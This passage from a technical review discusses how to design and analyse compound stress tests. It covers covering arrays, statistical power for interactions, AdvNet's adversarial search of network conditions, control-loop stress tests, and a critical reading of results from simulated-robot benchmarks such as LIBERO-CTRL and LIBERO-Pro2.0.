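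Applying a stress several times tests how well the system recovers. Eight ten-minute outages produce the same daily loss rate as one 80-minute outage, but the short ones show whether the camera clears its backlog between outages and whether each recovery uses energy that the camera does not regain. The tester has to keep measuring after the last outage, or a system that recovers slowly will score the same as one that recovers at once.

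### Letting the attacker adapt

The tester should let the attacker adapt to the degraded system, because a real attacker could. The attacker can recompute the patch on snowy pictures. An attacker who knows that the camera wakes less often on a low battery can also cross between wake-ups without a patch. A test that reuses the patch from the daylight test misses both attacks.

Across conditions, "the same attack" should mean the same limit on changes to the input, the same knowledge and the same search effort, with a new search in each condition. The measured interaction then includes whatever the attacker gains by adapting. Also testing the patch found in the original condition shows how much of the performance loss comes from that adaptation. The tester has to state what the attacker can observe, since a passer-by can see snow but probably not the battery level.

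### Checking that the task is still possible

Combining stress levels that are each reasonable can make the task impossible. Suppose 20 people cross the site in an hour under the severe energy limit. After standby, the camera has 500 mJ left. Even a perfect detector that woke only for people would need 20 × 28.7 = 574 mJ. No software could pass on this hardware, so a tester would learn nothing about the detector from a failure.

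With 12 people, the perfect detector needs 344 mJ. If the camera also requests acknowledgements, at about 6 mJ per attempt, and resends the 30% of reports that are lost, the total rises to about 450 mJ on average. The task is still possible, but the remaining 50 mJ covers only one false alarm from the motion sensor. Moving branches on a windy night could use that up in minutes, so the tester should take this into account before blaming the detector for a failure.

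The pictures need a similar check, because a picture has no usable correct answer if people cannot tell whether it shows a person. Arif and colleagues suggest a cut-off on image distance to separate plausible inputs from invalid ones, but they also found that only some pictures at the same distance were recognisable. The cut-off can therefore sort thousands of pictures, but someone still has to look at those near the boundary.

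### Choosing the outcome measure and stopping rule

Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary measure in advance and reporting a few secondary ones regardless of how well the system scores on them. For the camera, the primary measure could be the share of crossings that produce a correct report within 30 seconds. This covers the whole chain, including packet loss, which the detector's mAP would not reflect. Energy per correct report, false alarms and recovery time would be sensible secondary measures.

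The tester also has to choose the stopping rule in advance. This is usually a number of runs per condition for a grid, and a limit on time or trials for a search. A tester who stops at the first alarming result will tend to exaggerate the danger, because extreme results are partly due to chance.

### Grids and covering arrays

With four stressors at three levels each, testing every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 conditions. Testing one stressor at a time takes nine: the undisturbed condition and two more for each stressor. Krishnamachari calls this a good starting point but warns that it cannot detect interactions.

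A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any two factors (or three or more, in stronger versions). Kacker and colleagues give an example with nine factors, where the full grid has 172,800 tests and a pairwise covering array has 29. They justify the saving by the observation that few factors trigger most software failures. For the camera, nine conditions are enough (0 is absent, 1 moderate, 2 severe):

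| Condition | Attack | Drift | Packet loss | Energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These nine conditions take the same amount of testing as the one-at-a-time sweep and are much better at finding failures that need two stressors. But every condition except the undisturbed one combines exactly three stressors, so the array never tests one stressor alone or all four together.

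That makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose the camera fails only in condition 9. Other conditions rule out severe attack, severe drift and moderate packet loss as sole causes, but any two of them, or all three, could be responsible in combination. Averages can also mislead. If severe attack and severe drift lower success by 30 points, but only in combination, and nothing else has any effect, average success drops by 10 points both at moderate packet loss and with no energy limit, so both conditions appear harmful when neither is.

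When a test covers only some combinations of stressor levels, some effects can become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) notes that a full grid avoids aliasing, while a partial grid always has some if the analysis includes every possible interaction. A tester who wants to know which stressors interact can keep the full grid small by dropping the moderate severity level. With four stressors, that leaves 2⁴ = 16 conditions, enough to estimate all 15 effects: four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. This smaller grid cannot show what happens at moderate severity. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) observes that classical factorial experiments seldom go beyond four factors, because the number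 of effects soon outgrows a feasible sample.

Some studies report only the total difference between the combined result and the additive prediction, which can hide which stressors interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of instructions to code-writing language models, tests all 27 combinations of three factors at three levels each. It defines the three-way interaction as the combined result minus the sum of the baseline and the three separate effects. But that difference also includes every two-way interaction. Suppose a system's success rate is 90% under normal conditions, 85%, 80% and 85% under stressors A, B and C alone, and 60% under all three. The additive prediction is 70%, so the difference is −10 points. If the success rate under A and B together is 65%, where addition predicts 75%, and the other two pairs match their predictions, then the interaction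 between A and B accounts for the whole difference and the true three-way interaction is zero.

Some combinations are invalid, and a covering array has to exclude them. Kacker and colleagues give the example of Internet Explorer on Linux, where the browser does not run. The tester has to build a new array that avoids the forbidden pairs, because deleting an invalid test could also remove coverage of valid pairs. Each test in the camera's array covers six pairs, and five of them may be valid. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) looks for the smallest such arrays. For two-level factors without constraints, the formula it gives yields five tests for four factors and six for ten.

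Another option is to run some of the conditions and predict the rest. Arif and colleagues ran all tests with one or two image changes and trained a second model on the results to predict tests with three or four. Across five image and language tasks, the average error over groups of tests was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model. The same approach would require running 33 of the camera's 81 conditions. But it assumes that most of what happens in larger combinations can be predicted from pairs of stressors. Arif and colleagues say it does not apply to attacks computed from a model's gradients, which have no meaningful severity steps. Their results cover natural changes to inputs, without packet loss or energy limits.

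### What 400 runs per condition can show

With 400 independent runs and a success rate near 80%, the standard error for one condition is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{400}}=0.02,$$

or 2 percentage points. A simple difference compares two conditions, so its standard error is √2 times as large. A two-way interaction,

$$I_{ab}=S_{ab}-S_a-S_b+S_0,$$

compares four, so its standard error is twice as large. The 95% margins are therefore about ±5.5 points for the difference and ±8 for the interaction. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction, it would have to be about 11 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many runs.

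The full 16-condition grid makes better use of its 6,400 runs. If the tester averages the interaction between attack and drift over all settings of the other two stressors, every run contributes and the margin shrinks to about ±4 points. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, reports that the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended factorial experiments partly for this efficiency. However, the average interaction can be close to zero even if attack and drift interact strongly whenever the battery is low.

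Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of an average main effect. If it is also half as large, detecting it as reliably as the main effect takes 4² = 16 times the sample. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, four times the sample is enough, and if it is twice as large, no extra runs are needed. Stressors that do no harm alone but cause failure together fall into this last case.

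Comparing all four stressors with the additive prediction is less precise. The prediction uses the undisturbed result three times, which triples any error in that result. The margin of error is about ±15 points. Running the undisturbed condition 1,600 times instead of 400 reduces it to about ±11, and the extra runs take little computation because they need no attack search.

Matched tests can help more. The tester replays the same crossings under every condition, with the same random pattern of lost messages, and calculates the interaction separately for each crossing:

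$$c_i=Y_{ab,i}-Y_{a,i}-Y_{b,i}+Y_{0,i}.$$

Crossings that are easy enough to succeed in every condition, or hard enough to fail in every condition, have $c_i = 0$ and add no noise. If $c_i$ is zero for 90% of the 400 crossings and +1 or −1 for the rest, the margin is about ±3 points instead of ±8. Matching helps little if success depends mostly on chance that differs from run to run.

All these figures assume 400 independent runs. Krishnamachari warns against counting a million packets from one simulation as a million observations, since they share one network and one random seed. Likewise, 400 pictures of one person on one evening count as a single crossing. Krishnamachari also recommends running every condition within the same block, such as one site on one day, and in random order. Otherwise, a battery that cools through the evening could make the last condition look worse.

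### Searching for bad conditions with AdvNet

A grid tests only the levels the tester chose, and once timing is included, there are quickly too many possibilities to list. A search program can look for harmful combinations instead. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) does this for congestion control, the software that decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. It uses learning to find the attacks, but the programs it tests are conventional.

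The user of AdvNet first sets limits on the network conditions. In the main experiments, bandwidth could vary from 1 to 100 megabits per second and delay from 5 to 100 milliseconds, in intervals of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The size of the network's queue could also vary. AdvNet then generates random sequences of conditions within these limits and runs the program under test, called the target, through each sequence in a network emulator.

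If low speed were the only goal, AdvNet could just cut the connection. It therefore also needs a reference, which can be a calculation, such as the available bandwidth, or another program running under the same conditions. When higher performance is better, the score is

$$\frac{R-T}{\max(R,T)},$$

where $R$ and $T$ are the performance of the reference and the target. If the reference reaches 40 megabits per second and the target 8, the score is 0.8. On a dead connection, no program does better than the target, so the search gains nothing by producing one.

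A genetic algorithm keeps the highest-scoring sequences, swaps sections between them, changes some values at random and tests the results. It repeats this until it reaches a time limit, which was two hours in the largest comparison. On average, it scored 23% higher than random generation in the same time.

The highest score is partly luck, because the same conditions give slightly different results on each run. Ahmed and colleagues found that winning sequences scored significantly lower when tested again. They therefore reserve the last 10% of the time for re-testing the 25 best sequences, dropping the weaker half each round, and then evaluate the winner once more.

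Ahmed and colleagues compared each of 17 programs in the Linux kernel with the 16 others on two performance goals. In 448 of these 544 comparisons, AdvNet found conditions under which the target did worse than the reference. One search exposed a kernel bug that depended on timing. AdvNet kept the delay high for about a second and then cut it abruptly, so later packets overtook earlier ones. The sender, a program called BBR, re-sent a packet that was only late, the receiver mishandled the duplicate, and transmission stalled. A grid of fixed delays would not have found the bug, because a constant delay would not have reordered the packets.

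The AdvNet experiments combined changes in bandwidth and delay with limits on the queue. Packet loss occurred only when the queue overflowed, and the experiments did not include drift, adversarial inputs or energy limits. AdvNet fixes each sequence before the run starts, so it can adapt to the target between trials but not during one. Ahmed and colleagues rejected using a live attacker, which could react during a trial, because keeping the attacker, target and reference synchronized proved unreliable.

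A search also cannot replace a grid. It shows that a bad case exists, but because it targets such cases, the share of its trials that fail cannot be used to estimate how often the system would fail in the field.

### Stress tests that break a controller's assumptions

In *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues look for tests at the edge of what they call the design scope, the situations in which a controller's design assumptions hold, or fail without affecting behaviour. Control theory guarantees good behaviour if those assumptions hold. One example is the assumption that a drone's thrust stays proportional to the command, which fails when its motors reach full power. The researchers tested controllers for a drone, an electric motor and an aircraft.

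Each test is a repeating series of commands,

$$r(t)=\alpha\,\phi(\gamma t),$$

where the shape $\phi$ might be a square wave, $\alpha$ sets the size of the changes and $\gamma$ their speed. The engineers first choose a realistic range of sizes and speeds. The method then sends smooth sine waves and, at each speed, narrows down the size at which the system starts to misbehave. Larger commands would fail trivially, so it discards them. It tests more complicated shapes in the remaining area, where failure is possible but not certain.

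Misbehaviour is usually measured by the control error, the distance between the desired and actual states, as *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024) describes. But a drone that cannot follow very rapid commands has a large error even when it behaves as designed. Mandrioli and colleagues instead look for frequencies in the drone's movement that were not in the command, and divide the strongest of these by the strongest frequency in the command.

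In their simplified drone simulation, a command to move up and down by 1.5 metres every ten seconds briefly pushed the motors to their limit, but the drone still followed it and scored 0.01. A command to move 3.5 metres every five seconds made the drone overshoot to 4.5 metres and scored 0.16. Larger and faster commands both demand more thrust, so combining them takes the drone outside its design scope sooner. Across the three systems, the tests kept the motors or other actuators at their limits for 0% to 95% of the time.

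The search for the maximum size relies on the assumption that larger commands always cause more misbehaviour, but in the simulation a 0.6-metre command scored 0.05, higher than the 1.5-metre command. Mandrioli and colleagues attributed this to numerical noise. For compound tests in general, the result is a reason to also check a few conditions below the supposed limit.

These tests combined only two stressors, the size and speed of commands within one control loop. Mandrioli and colleagues also list two assumptions closer to compound testing, that separate control loops do not disturb each other and that switching modes does no harm. They left both for later, arguing that a loop that performs badly alone is unlikely to perform better when others disturb it.

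### The objection that enough stress breaks anything

A failed compound test proves little when the stresses are extreme. If every possible system would score zero, the result cannot distinguish a good system from a bad one.

Requiring scenarios to be plausible rules out many such cases. Each level should be consistent with the site's records, the hardware's specifications or what a realistic attacker could do. The combination should be too, because four levels that each occur one night in a hundred may never occur together.

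Designers can rule out plausible but hopeless conditions by requiring a feasible reference solution. If another system completes the task under the same conditions, the tested system's failure was avoidable. In AdvNet, the reference can be a second program that was actually run. For the camera, it could be a person looking at the same pictures, combined with the energy calculation above. A weak reference can hide failures, so a test that finds no gap may have used the wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues found that only 6 of 16 reference programs exposed a large weakness in BBR when they weighted speed and delay equally.

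The remaining dispute is about how much rare failures matter, so the tester should report how likely each combination is. If a combination occurs on 1% of nights and raises the failure rate from 20% to 60%, it adds 0.4 percentage points to the average over the year. An owner might reasonably accept that, unless an intruder can choose to act on one of those nights. For attacks, listing the knowledge, equipment and access required is more useful than inventing a probability. Likelihood matters less when the aim is to find defects. Ahmed and colleagues argue that bad conditions are worth finding even if networks do not currently produce them. The kernel bug supports this view, since developers can fix a bug without knowing how often it occurs.

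### What a report must contain

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes five elements for a complete stress-test result. The paper is about people working with unreliable AI, but the elements also fit the camera. They are the function to protect (here, correct reports within 30 seconds), the baseline, the exact challenge, how long the tester kept observing afterwards, and the measurements that help explain the outcome, such as battery voltage and lost messages.

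The description of a compound scenario has to include each stressor's severity, point of injection, start and duration, and how the tester chose the levels. It should also include what the attacker knew and whether the tester recomputed the attack for each condition. Readers need the result for each stressor alone, the null model, the number of independent runs and the margin of error. If the tests are matched, the report should give emergent failures and compensated successes separately.

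A report on a search should also give the limits, the reference, the time allowed and the winning combination's score on re-testing. The report should list the conditions the tester excluded as impossible or implausible, with reasons, and those in which the stressors did no harm. If it lists only the failures, readers cannot tell how many combinations the tester tried.

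## Experiments on simulated robots

The most direct measurements of how stressors interact come from simulated robots, because a simulator can restart exactly the same scene with different stressors switched on, as matched tests require. Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks in which a simulated arm moves household objects on a table, for example putting a bowl on a plate. The tasks are divided into four suites of ten: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The controller is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements. The best of these models complete over 95% of the tasks under normal conditions.

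The stressors were mostly forms of drift and hardware faults, such as a moved camera, a reworded instruction or a worn joint. Experimenters set the severity of each stressor by hand or at random, so no attacker searched for the worst case. The simulator produced the delays and missing images without a real network, and no controller had an energy limit. Only the study of worn joints also used physical robots, and it did not combine stressors on them in a controlled way.

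### Six stressors at once

LIBERO-CTRL, the benchmark by Sawada and Kasahara, has six stressors, which they call axes:

- camera: the outside camera moves or turns
- lighting: the brightness, colour or direction of the light changes
- robot pose: the gripper starts somewhere else
- sensor: the pictures contain noise, blur or compression errors
- actuation: the arm follows commands late or inaccurately
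- language: the instruction has the same meaning in different words

To put the first five on a common scale, Sawada and Kasahara divide each change $\Delta p_i$ by a typical size $\sigma_i$ for that parameter and calculate

$$r=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\Delta p_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}.$$

The three severities are r = 2, 4 and 8. At r = 8, a change to one parameter alone could turn the camera 28° around the scene or delay the arm by 130 milliseconds. Language has no such scale, so its three severities are increasingly thorough rewrites.

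For each of the 40 tasks, the researchers picked ten starting positions and assigned each one a fixed change on every axis, which gave 400 matched configurations. At each of three severities, a controller attempted every configuration seven times: once under each stressor alone and once under all six at the same values. Each controller therefore made 8,400 runs under stress. Each also made 2,000 undisturbed runs, for a total of 62,400 runs across the six controllers.

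The net effect below is the compensated-success rate minus the emergent-failure rate. All figures are percentages of the 400 configurations.

| Controller and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.50 | 13.75 | +0.25 | −6.00 to +6.51 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.50 | 12.50 | −4.00 | −10.00 to +2.25 |
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75 | 8.75 | −1.00 | includes zero |
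| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75 | 11.75 | −11.00 | −19.50 to −2.75 |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25 | 13.25 | −7.00 | −13.50 to −0.50 |

With OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, 54 configurations failed only when the stresses were combined, and 55 succeeded under the combined stresses despite failing earlier. In all, 109 configurations changed outcome, but the totals differ by only one.

At the mildest severity, VLA-JEPA failed 52 of the 400 combined runs. In 39 of them, or 75%, it had passed all six separate tests on the same configuration. These failures are weaker evidence of interaction than they appear, because VLA-JEPA also completed 35 of the 48 combined runs on configurations where it had failed at least one separate test. It failed the combined run in 11% of the configurations that had passed every separate test and in 27% of the others, so the separate results predicted the combined outcome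 only weakly.

Chance could produce much of this pattern, because VLA-JEPA acts partly at random and a borderline grasp may succeed on one run and slip on the next. OpenVLA-OFT does not act at random, so randomness in the controller cannot explain its 109 changes, but almost any small change in conditions could alter the outcome of a borderline grasp. Rerunning each configuration with a slightly different camera angle of the same severity could show how many outcomes change for that reason, but Sawada and Kasahara did not include this comparison. They did find that leaving out configurations that fail even without stressors made little difference in almost all conditions.

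The net effect is better evidence that combining the stresses itself matters. Its interval excludes zero for 10 of the 18 pairs of controller and severity, and chance alone would produce about one. Sawada and Kasahara repeated all the stressed runs for the three controllers that act partly at random. The emergent-failure rate changed by at most 2.25 points and the compensated-success rate by at most 2.75, but the difference between them was less stable. At the middle severity, the effect for π0.5 shrank from −7 points to −3, and a gain of 5.5 points for SmolVLA was no longer distinguishable from zero. Larger effects persisted, including the loss for VLA-JEPA at the middle severity.

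SmolVLA completes only 76% of tasks under normal conditions, so chance failures in the six separate runs could explain its gain, which therefore doesn't show that the stressors helped. A sixth controller, PredVLA, could show almost no change of either kind, because rewording the instruction nearly always made it fail and its success rate under combined stressors never exceeded 1.2%.

Sawada and Kasahara also report that failures under different stressors overlap more than they would if they were independent, for example by 4.6 points with OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest severity. This is weak evidence of shared vulnerability, because OpenVLA-OFT fails 3.3% of tasks even without stressors. If it failed on the same configurations every time, those failures alone would look like an overlap of 15 points.

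The combined runs always included all six stressors, so they cannot show whether a particular pair caused the emergent failures.

### Pairs of stressors

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of stressors in *LIBERO-Plus*. Their seven stressors are similar to those in LIBERO-CTRL, but changes to the background and object layout replace actuation errors. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% without stressors, 92.4% with a new background, 76.7% with image noise, 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% with the arm starting in a different pose.

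For each pair, they calculate a "compositionality gap", the covariance between the two stressors among successful runs. A negative gap means that the pair is harder than the separate results predict. The definition is easier to interpret after some algebra. If $s_{00}$ is the success rate without stressors, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates under each one alone and $s_{11}$ the rate under both, the gap simplifies to

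$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

Its sign depends only on whether $s_{11}$ is above or below $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, the value predicted by multiplying success rates. For a moved camera combined with picture noise, that value is 0.597 × 0.767 / 0.971, or 47%.

The gap can mislead because its denominator makes it small. If OpenVLA-OFT scored 40% under both stressors, it would be 7 percentage points below the prediction, but the gap would be only −0.009. A reader who interpreted that as a loss of about one percentage point would underestimate the interaction.

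Fei and colleagues made 2,000 repeated runs for the pair tests. Sawada and Kasahara take the results as evidence that the effects of stressors do not always combine simply, even in the totals. They also point out that the tests did not link the outcomes for individual cases, so emergent failures and compensated successes could have cancelled out unnoticed.

Predicting other pairs from published single-stressor scores requires considering how researchers selected the test cases. According to its supplement, *LIBERO-Plus* (2026, conference version) generated 14,000 cases and removed those that all or most of its baseline models solved, which left 10,030. This avoids a ceiling effect but makes each stressor look more harmful than it was in the original cases. Multiplying two of these scores and dividing by the success rate on ordinary LIBERO tasks would therefore predict too little success for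 the pair, and could hide a harmful interaction.

One stressor can also dominate every pair that includes it. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method with an 88.4% success rate under a moved camera, up from 80.2% for an earlier controller. With a changed starting pose, the success rate rose by only 0.3 points, to about 37%. Until a controller copes better with a new starting pose, tests that combine it with another stressor will mostly measure this known weakness.

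### A fall to one task in eight

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports much larger drops. The benchmark has 22 static stressors, set before a run starts, and 20 runtime stressors, which strike while the arm is moving. Five controllers also faced 20 combinations of two or three stressors. Three combinations caused a collapse, and they involved these four stressors:

- S09 changes the shape of an object or container and the position from which the object has to go in, while leaving enough room for it to fit.
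- S13 changes the colour, texture or shine of the object or its destination.
- S22 changes the texture of the table but not its shape or friction.
- D13 delays commands to the arm and the gripper by different amounts during the run.

The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Controller | S09 | S13 | S22 | D13 | S09 + S13 | S09 + D13 | S09 + S22 + D13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 69.6 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
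| π0.5 | 70.0 | 92.5 | 94.2 | 83.8 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Anchor-Align | 72.5 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| FastWAM | 80.3 | 91.2 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 9.2 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 81.7 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 12.1 |

In these three cases, success rates are 69.6% to 99.2% under single stressors and 9.2% to 12.9% under combined ones. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares each combined result with the lowest single-stressor result, and cautions that a lower combined score does not establish an interaction, because independent failures also accumulate. Here, that accumulation is far too small to explain the drop. For OpenVLA-OFT under S09 and S13, multiplying the single-stressor success rates gives an expected 67.5%, but the measured rate is 12.5%.

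The 15 combined scores are suspiciously similar, all within four points of each other. The five controllers differ in design and in how well they handle S09 alone, and a change of colour has little in common with a timing fault. The evaluation uses eight tasks, and one task in eight is 12.5%. The simplest explanation is that the controllers almost always completed one task and almost always failed the other seven.

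The benchmark's published results do not give combined scores for each task, but the single-stressor scores allow a partial check. Two of the eight tasks, both from the Spatial suite, involve putting a bowl on a plate. The five controllers scored 82% to 98% on these tasks under S09 alone and 88% to 100% under S13 alone. Even if every success in the combined test came from these two tasks, a quarter of the total, their success rate could not exceed 4 × 12.9, or 52%. An interaction would therefore have to make a recoloured object or plate cut success by at least 30 points, in tasks with no narrow opening to miss.

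Other combinations also look odd. The five controllers succeed 15% to 21% of the time when an object blocks the destination (D03). They succeed 60% to 81% of the time when the simulator also knocks the arm's joints out of position (D19), although this does not clear the destination. OpenVLA-OFT scores 38% when the camera moves during the run, but 81% when the same test also adds a distracting object and a new table texture. For π0.5, the combination lowers the score. It scores 65% when it loses the object on the way and 94% when someone restates the instruction, but 17.5% when both happen.

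None of the 100 combined scores exceeds 87.1%. Cosmos Policy, for example, scores at least 96.7% with a recoloured object, a new table texture or a temporary lighting change alone, but 86.7% with all three. If one of the eight tasks failed in every combination, no combined score could exceed 87.5%, which could explain the limit.

These patterns suggest that some combined scenes applied the stressors differently from the separate tests, or that some of the combined tasks were impossible. Reviewers checked the single-stressor scenes in six rounds, watching π0.5 attempt each scene twice per round. The evaluation set contains 335 validated scenes, one for each pairing of eight tasks with 42 stressors, except for one pairing that did not apply. This count cannot include the combined scenes, because 20 combinations on eight tasks would have added as many as 160 more.

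The stressors may still interact, especially S09 with D13, where a badly timed gripper could miss a narrow opening. Results for each task and one successful run of each combined scene, perhaps with a person steering the arm, would show whether the tasks were feasible. Without them, the collapse is weak evidence about how these stressors interact.

### A frozen picture and a dropped object

Another experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gives more useful evidence on interaction, although its purpose was to test whether controllers use new camera images after something changes. It combines each of the 20 runtime stressors with a frozen camera image. The freeze begins just before the disturbance and lasts for an eighth of an undisturbed run's steps. The results include all four conditions needed to calculate a two-way interaction: neither stressor, each alone, and both.

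Averaged over the 20 disturbances, the combined loss was 4 to 20 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses, depending on the controller. Much of this difference is a floor effect, because success cannot fall below zero. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.1% of the time normally, 45.6% with a frozen picture and 5.4% when the target object moves. Its separate losses add up to 143 points, but it can lose at most 97.1.

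In the dropped-object test, the simulator takes the object from the gripper and puts it down within reach. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Controller | Normal | Frozen picture | Dropped object | Both | Predicted by adding losses | Predicted by multiplying rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 41.9 | 18.3 | 1.3 | below 0 | 7.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 88.1 | 65.3 | 19.4 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
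| Anchor-Align | 91.3 | 71.3 | 21.9 | 12.5 | 1.9 | 17.1 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 83.8 | 38.2 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 32.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 84.4 | 32.5 | 3.8 | 19.4 | 28.1 |

All five controllers did worse than multiplication predicts, and three also did worse than addition predicts. The effect is largest for π0.5, which copes well with a frozen picture and fairly well with a dropped object, but rarely with both. A likely reason is that the robot needs a current picture to see that the object has gone, but the picture is frozen at that moment.

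A frozen picture can help when the camera moves. In that case, π0.5 succeeded in 16.3% of runs with new pictures and 38.8% with a frozen one. Three of the other four controllers also did better with the frozen picture, presumably because an old view from the familiar position was more useful than a new one from an unfamiliar angle.

The percentages imply that the frozen runs were a separate, smaller batch, so an unintended difference in the set-up could also look like an interaction. The frozen runs also come from the same benchmark as the doubtful combinations. But the pattern has a plausible physical explanation and differs between controllers, as a real effect would.

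### A walking robot with hidden sensors

Banerjee and Goan tested Walker2D, a two-legged robot that has to walk forward without falling. They trained its controller for eight million steps under normal conditions. In the tests, they hid some of the sensor readings and either delayed the robot's actions or made its torso heavier.

In the headline case, the combined loss was 77%, against an additive prediction of 46%. But in about three-quarters of the 120 configurations, the combined loss was no larger than the additive prediction. Banerjee and Goan count a super-additive loss as meaningful if it exceeds the prediction by more than 5% of normal performance, and about 13% of the configurations met this criterion. Another 12% exceeded the prediction by a smaller amount, which they do not treat as reliable.

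Banerjee and Goan call the headline case representative of high severity, but it exceeded the prediction by 31 points, and they count any excess above 20 points among their worst cases. The largest excess was 52 points. Severe interactions do occur, but most of the combinations tested did not produce one.

The 13% also depends on the null model. A multiplicative model always predicts a smaller combined loss than an additive one, so at least as many configurations would have exceeded its prediction by the same margin.

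Delay seems to make interaction more common. A meaningful super-additive loss occurred in about 23% of the configurations with delayed actions and 9% of those without. This fits Banerjee and Goan's explanation that delay deprives the robot of feedback. The reported percentages are consistent with roughly 30 to 40 configurations with delay, of which seven to nine were super-additive. With so few cases, a second experiment could easily find a much smaller difference.

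### Testing the coefficient κ

Banerjee and Goan also propose a warning signal, the compound uncertainty coefficient κ. It should be high when a robot can't work out where it is without knowing how its body responds, and can't work out how its body responds without knowing where it is. They define it as the mutual information between the robot's state $s$ and its dynamics $\theta$, calculated from what the robot currently believes about both:

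$$\kappa=H(s)+H(\theta)-H(s,\theta).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is zero if learning one quantity would reveal nothing about the other. Calculating it exactly would take too long on a robot, so Banerjee and Goan drop the last term and use a substitute:

$$\kappa\approx\sigma_\theta+\sigma_s,\qquad \sigma_s=m+d\,(1+m).$$

The first part, $\sigma_\theta$, measures how badly five small neural networks predict the robot's next movement. The networks were trained on 300 steps of normal walking, and $\sigma_\theta$ rises from 0 to 1 as their error grows. The second part, $\sigma_s$, comes directly from the experiment's settings. Here $m$ is the share of sensor readings that the experimenters hid, and $d$ is 0.3 for each step of delay, up to 1.

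Without the joint term, the sum can't distinguish linked uncertainties from unrelated ones. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two places and, independently, equally likely to have either of two faults. Each uncertainty contributes one bit of entropy, so the sum is two bits, but the mutual information is zero. Banerjee and Goan justify the sum as an upper bound by arguing that joint entropy is never negative. That is true for discrete quantities, but the entropy of a continuous quantity such as position can be negative.

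The settings also account for much of the reported increase. The average κ was 0.036 under normal conditions, 0.089 with hidden sensors, 0.332 with delay and 0.496 with both. Since $\sigma_\theta$ cannot be negative, the delay must have been one step, which adds a constant 0.30 to κ. The remaining 0.032 is the measured part. It is slightly less than under normal conditions, so the delay did not increase the prediction error on average.

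When both stressors are applied, the formula includes a product term, $dm$, which makes κ rise by more than the sum of the two effects regardless of what the robot does. This term adds at most 0.03 here because $m$ cannot exceed 0.089. But if the combined run used the same masking and delay as the separate runs, those settings account for 0.30 to 0.42 of the total of 0.496.

The remaining 0.08 to 0.20 is prediction error, at least twice the normal level. The combination does cause this increase, but the increase need not reflect linked uncertainties. The robot falls over in the combined condition, and networks trained only on normal walking would predict a fallen robot's movements badly.

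Banerjee and Goan report that κ spiked to 1.376 shortly before the robot lost speed. The settings stay constant after onset, so the prediction error must have caused the spike. If spikes reliably come before falls, the prediction error could serve as a warning without κ. But the evidence so far is one representative run. The alarm threshold of 0.5 lies just above the average for the combined condition, so much of the time the signal would not have triggered the robot's safety response.

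A working robot would also have to estimate what share of its readings is missing and how late its actions are, whereas the test of κ supplied both values.

### Worn joints

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested 17 stressors on instructions, pictures, surroundings and actions, and found that controllers were most fragile when their actions changed. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, looked at mechanical causes of such changes. Their benchmark, RoboStress, simulates four faults in the joints of a robot arm:

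- friction, which is strongest at low speed
- backlash, a gap between gear teeth that the motor has to cross when a joint reverses
- compliance, or bending under load
- errors in the allowance for the arm's own weight

Lee and colleagues tested each fault alone at the same full severity as in their scenarios for worn arms, so the combined results can be compared with null models. The controller π0 scored 91.1% with no faults, 36.8% with friction, 68.0% with backlash and 74.1% with compliance.

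| Faults in all seven joints | Measured success (%) | Multiplied rates (%) | Added losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and backlash | 26.8 | 27.5 | 13.7 |
| Friction, backlash and compliance | 23.0 | 22.3 | below 0 |

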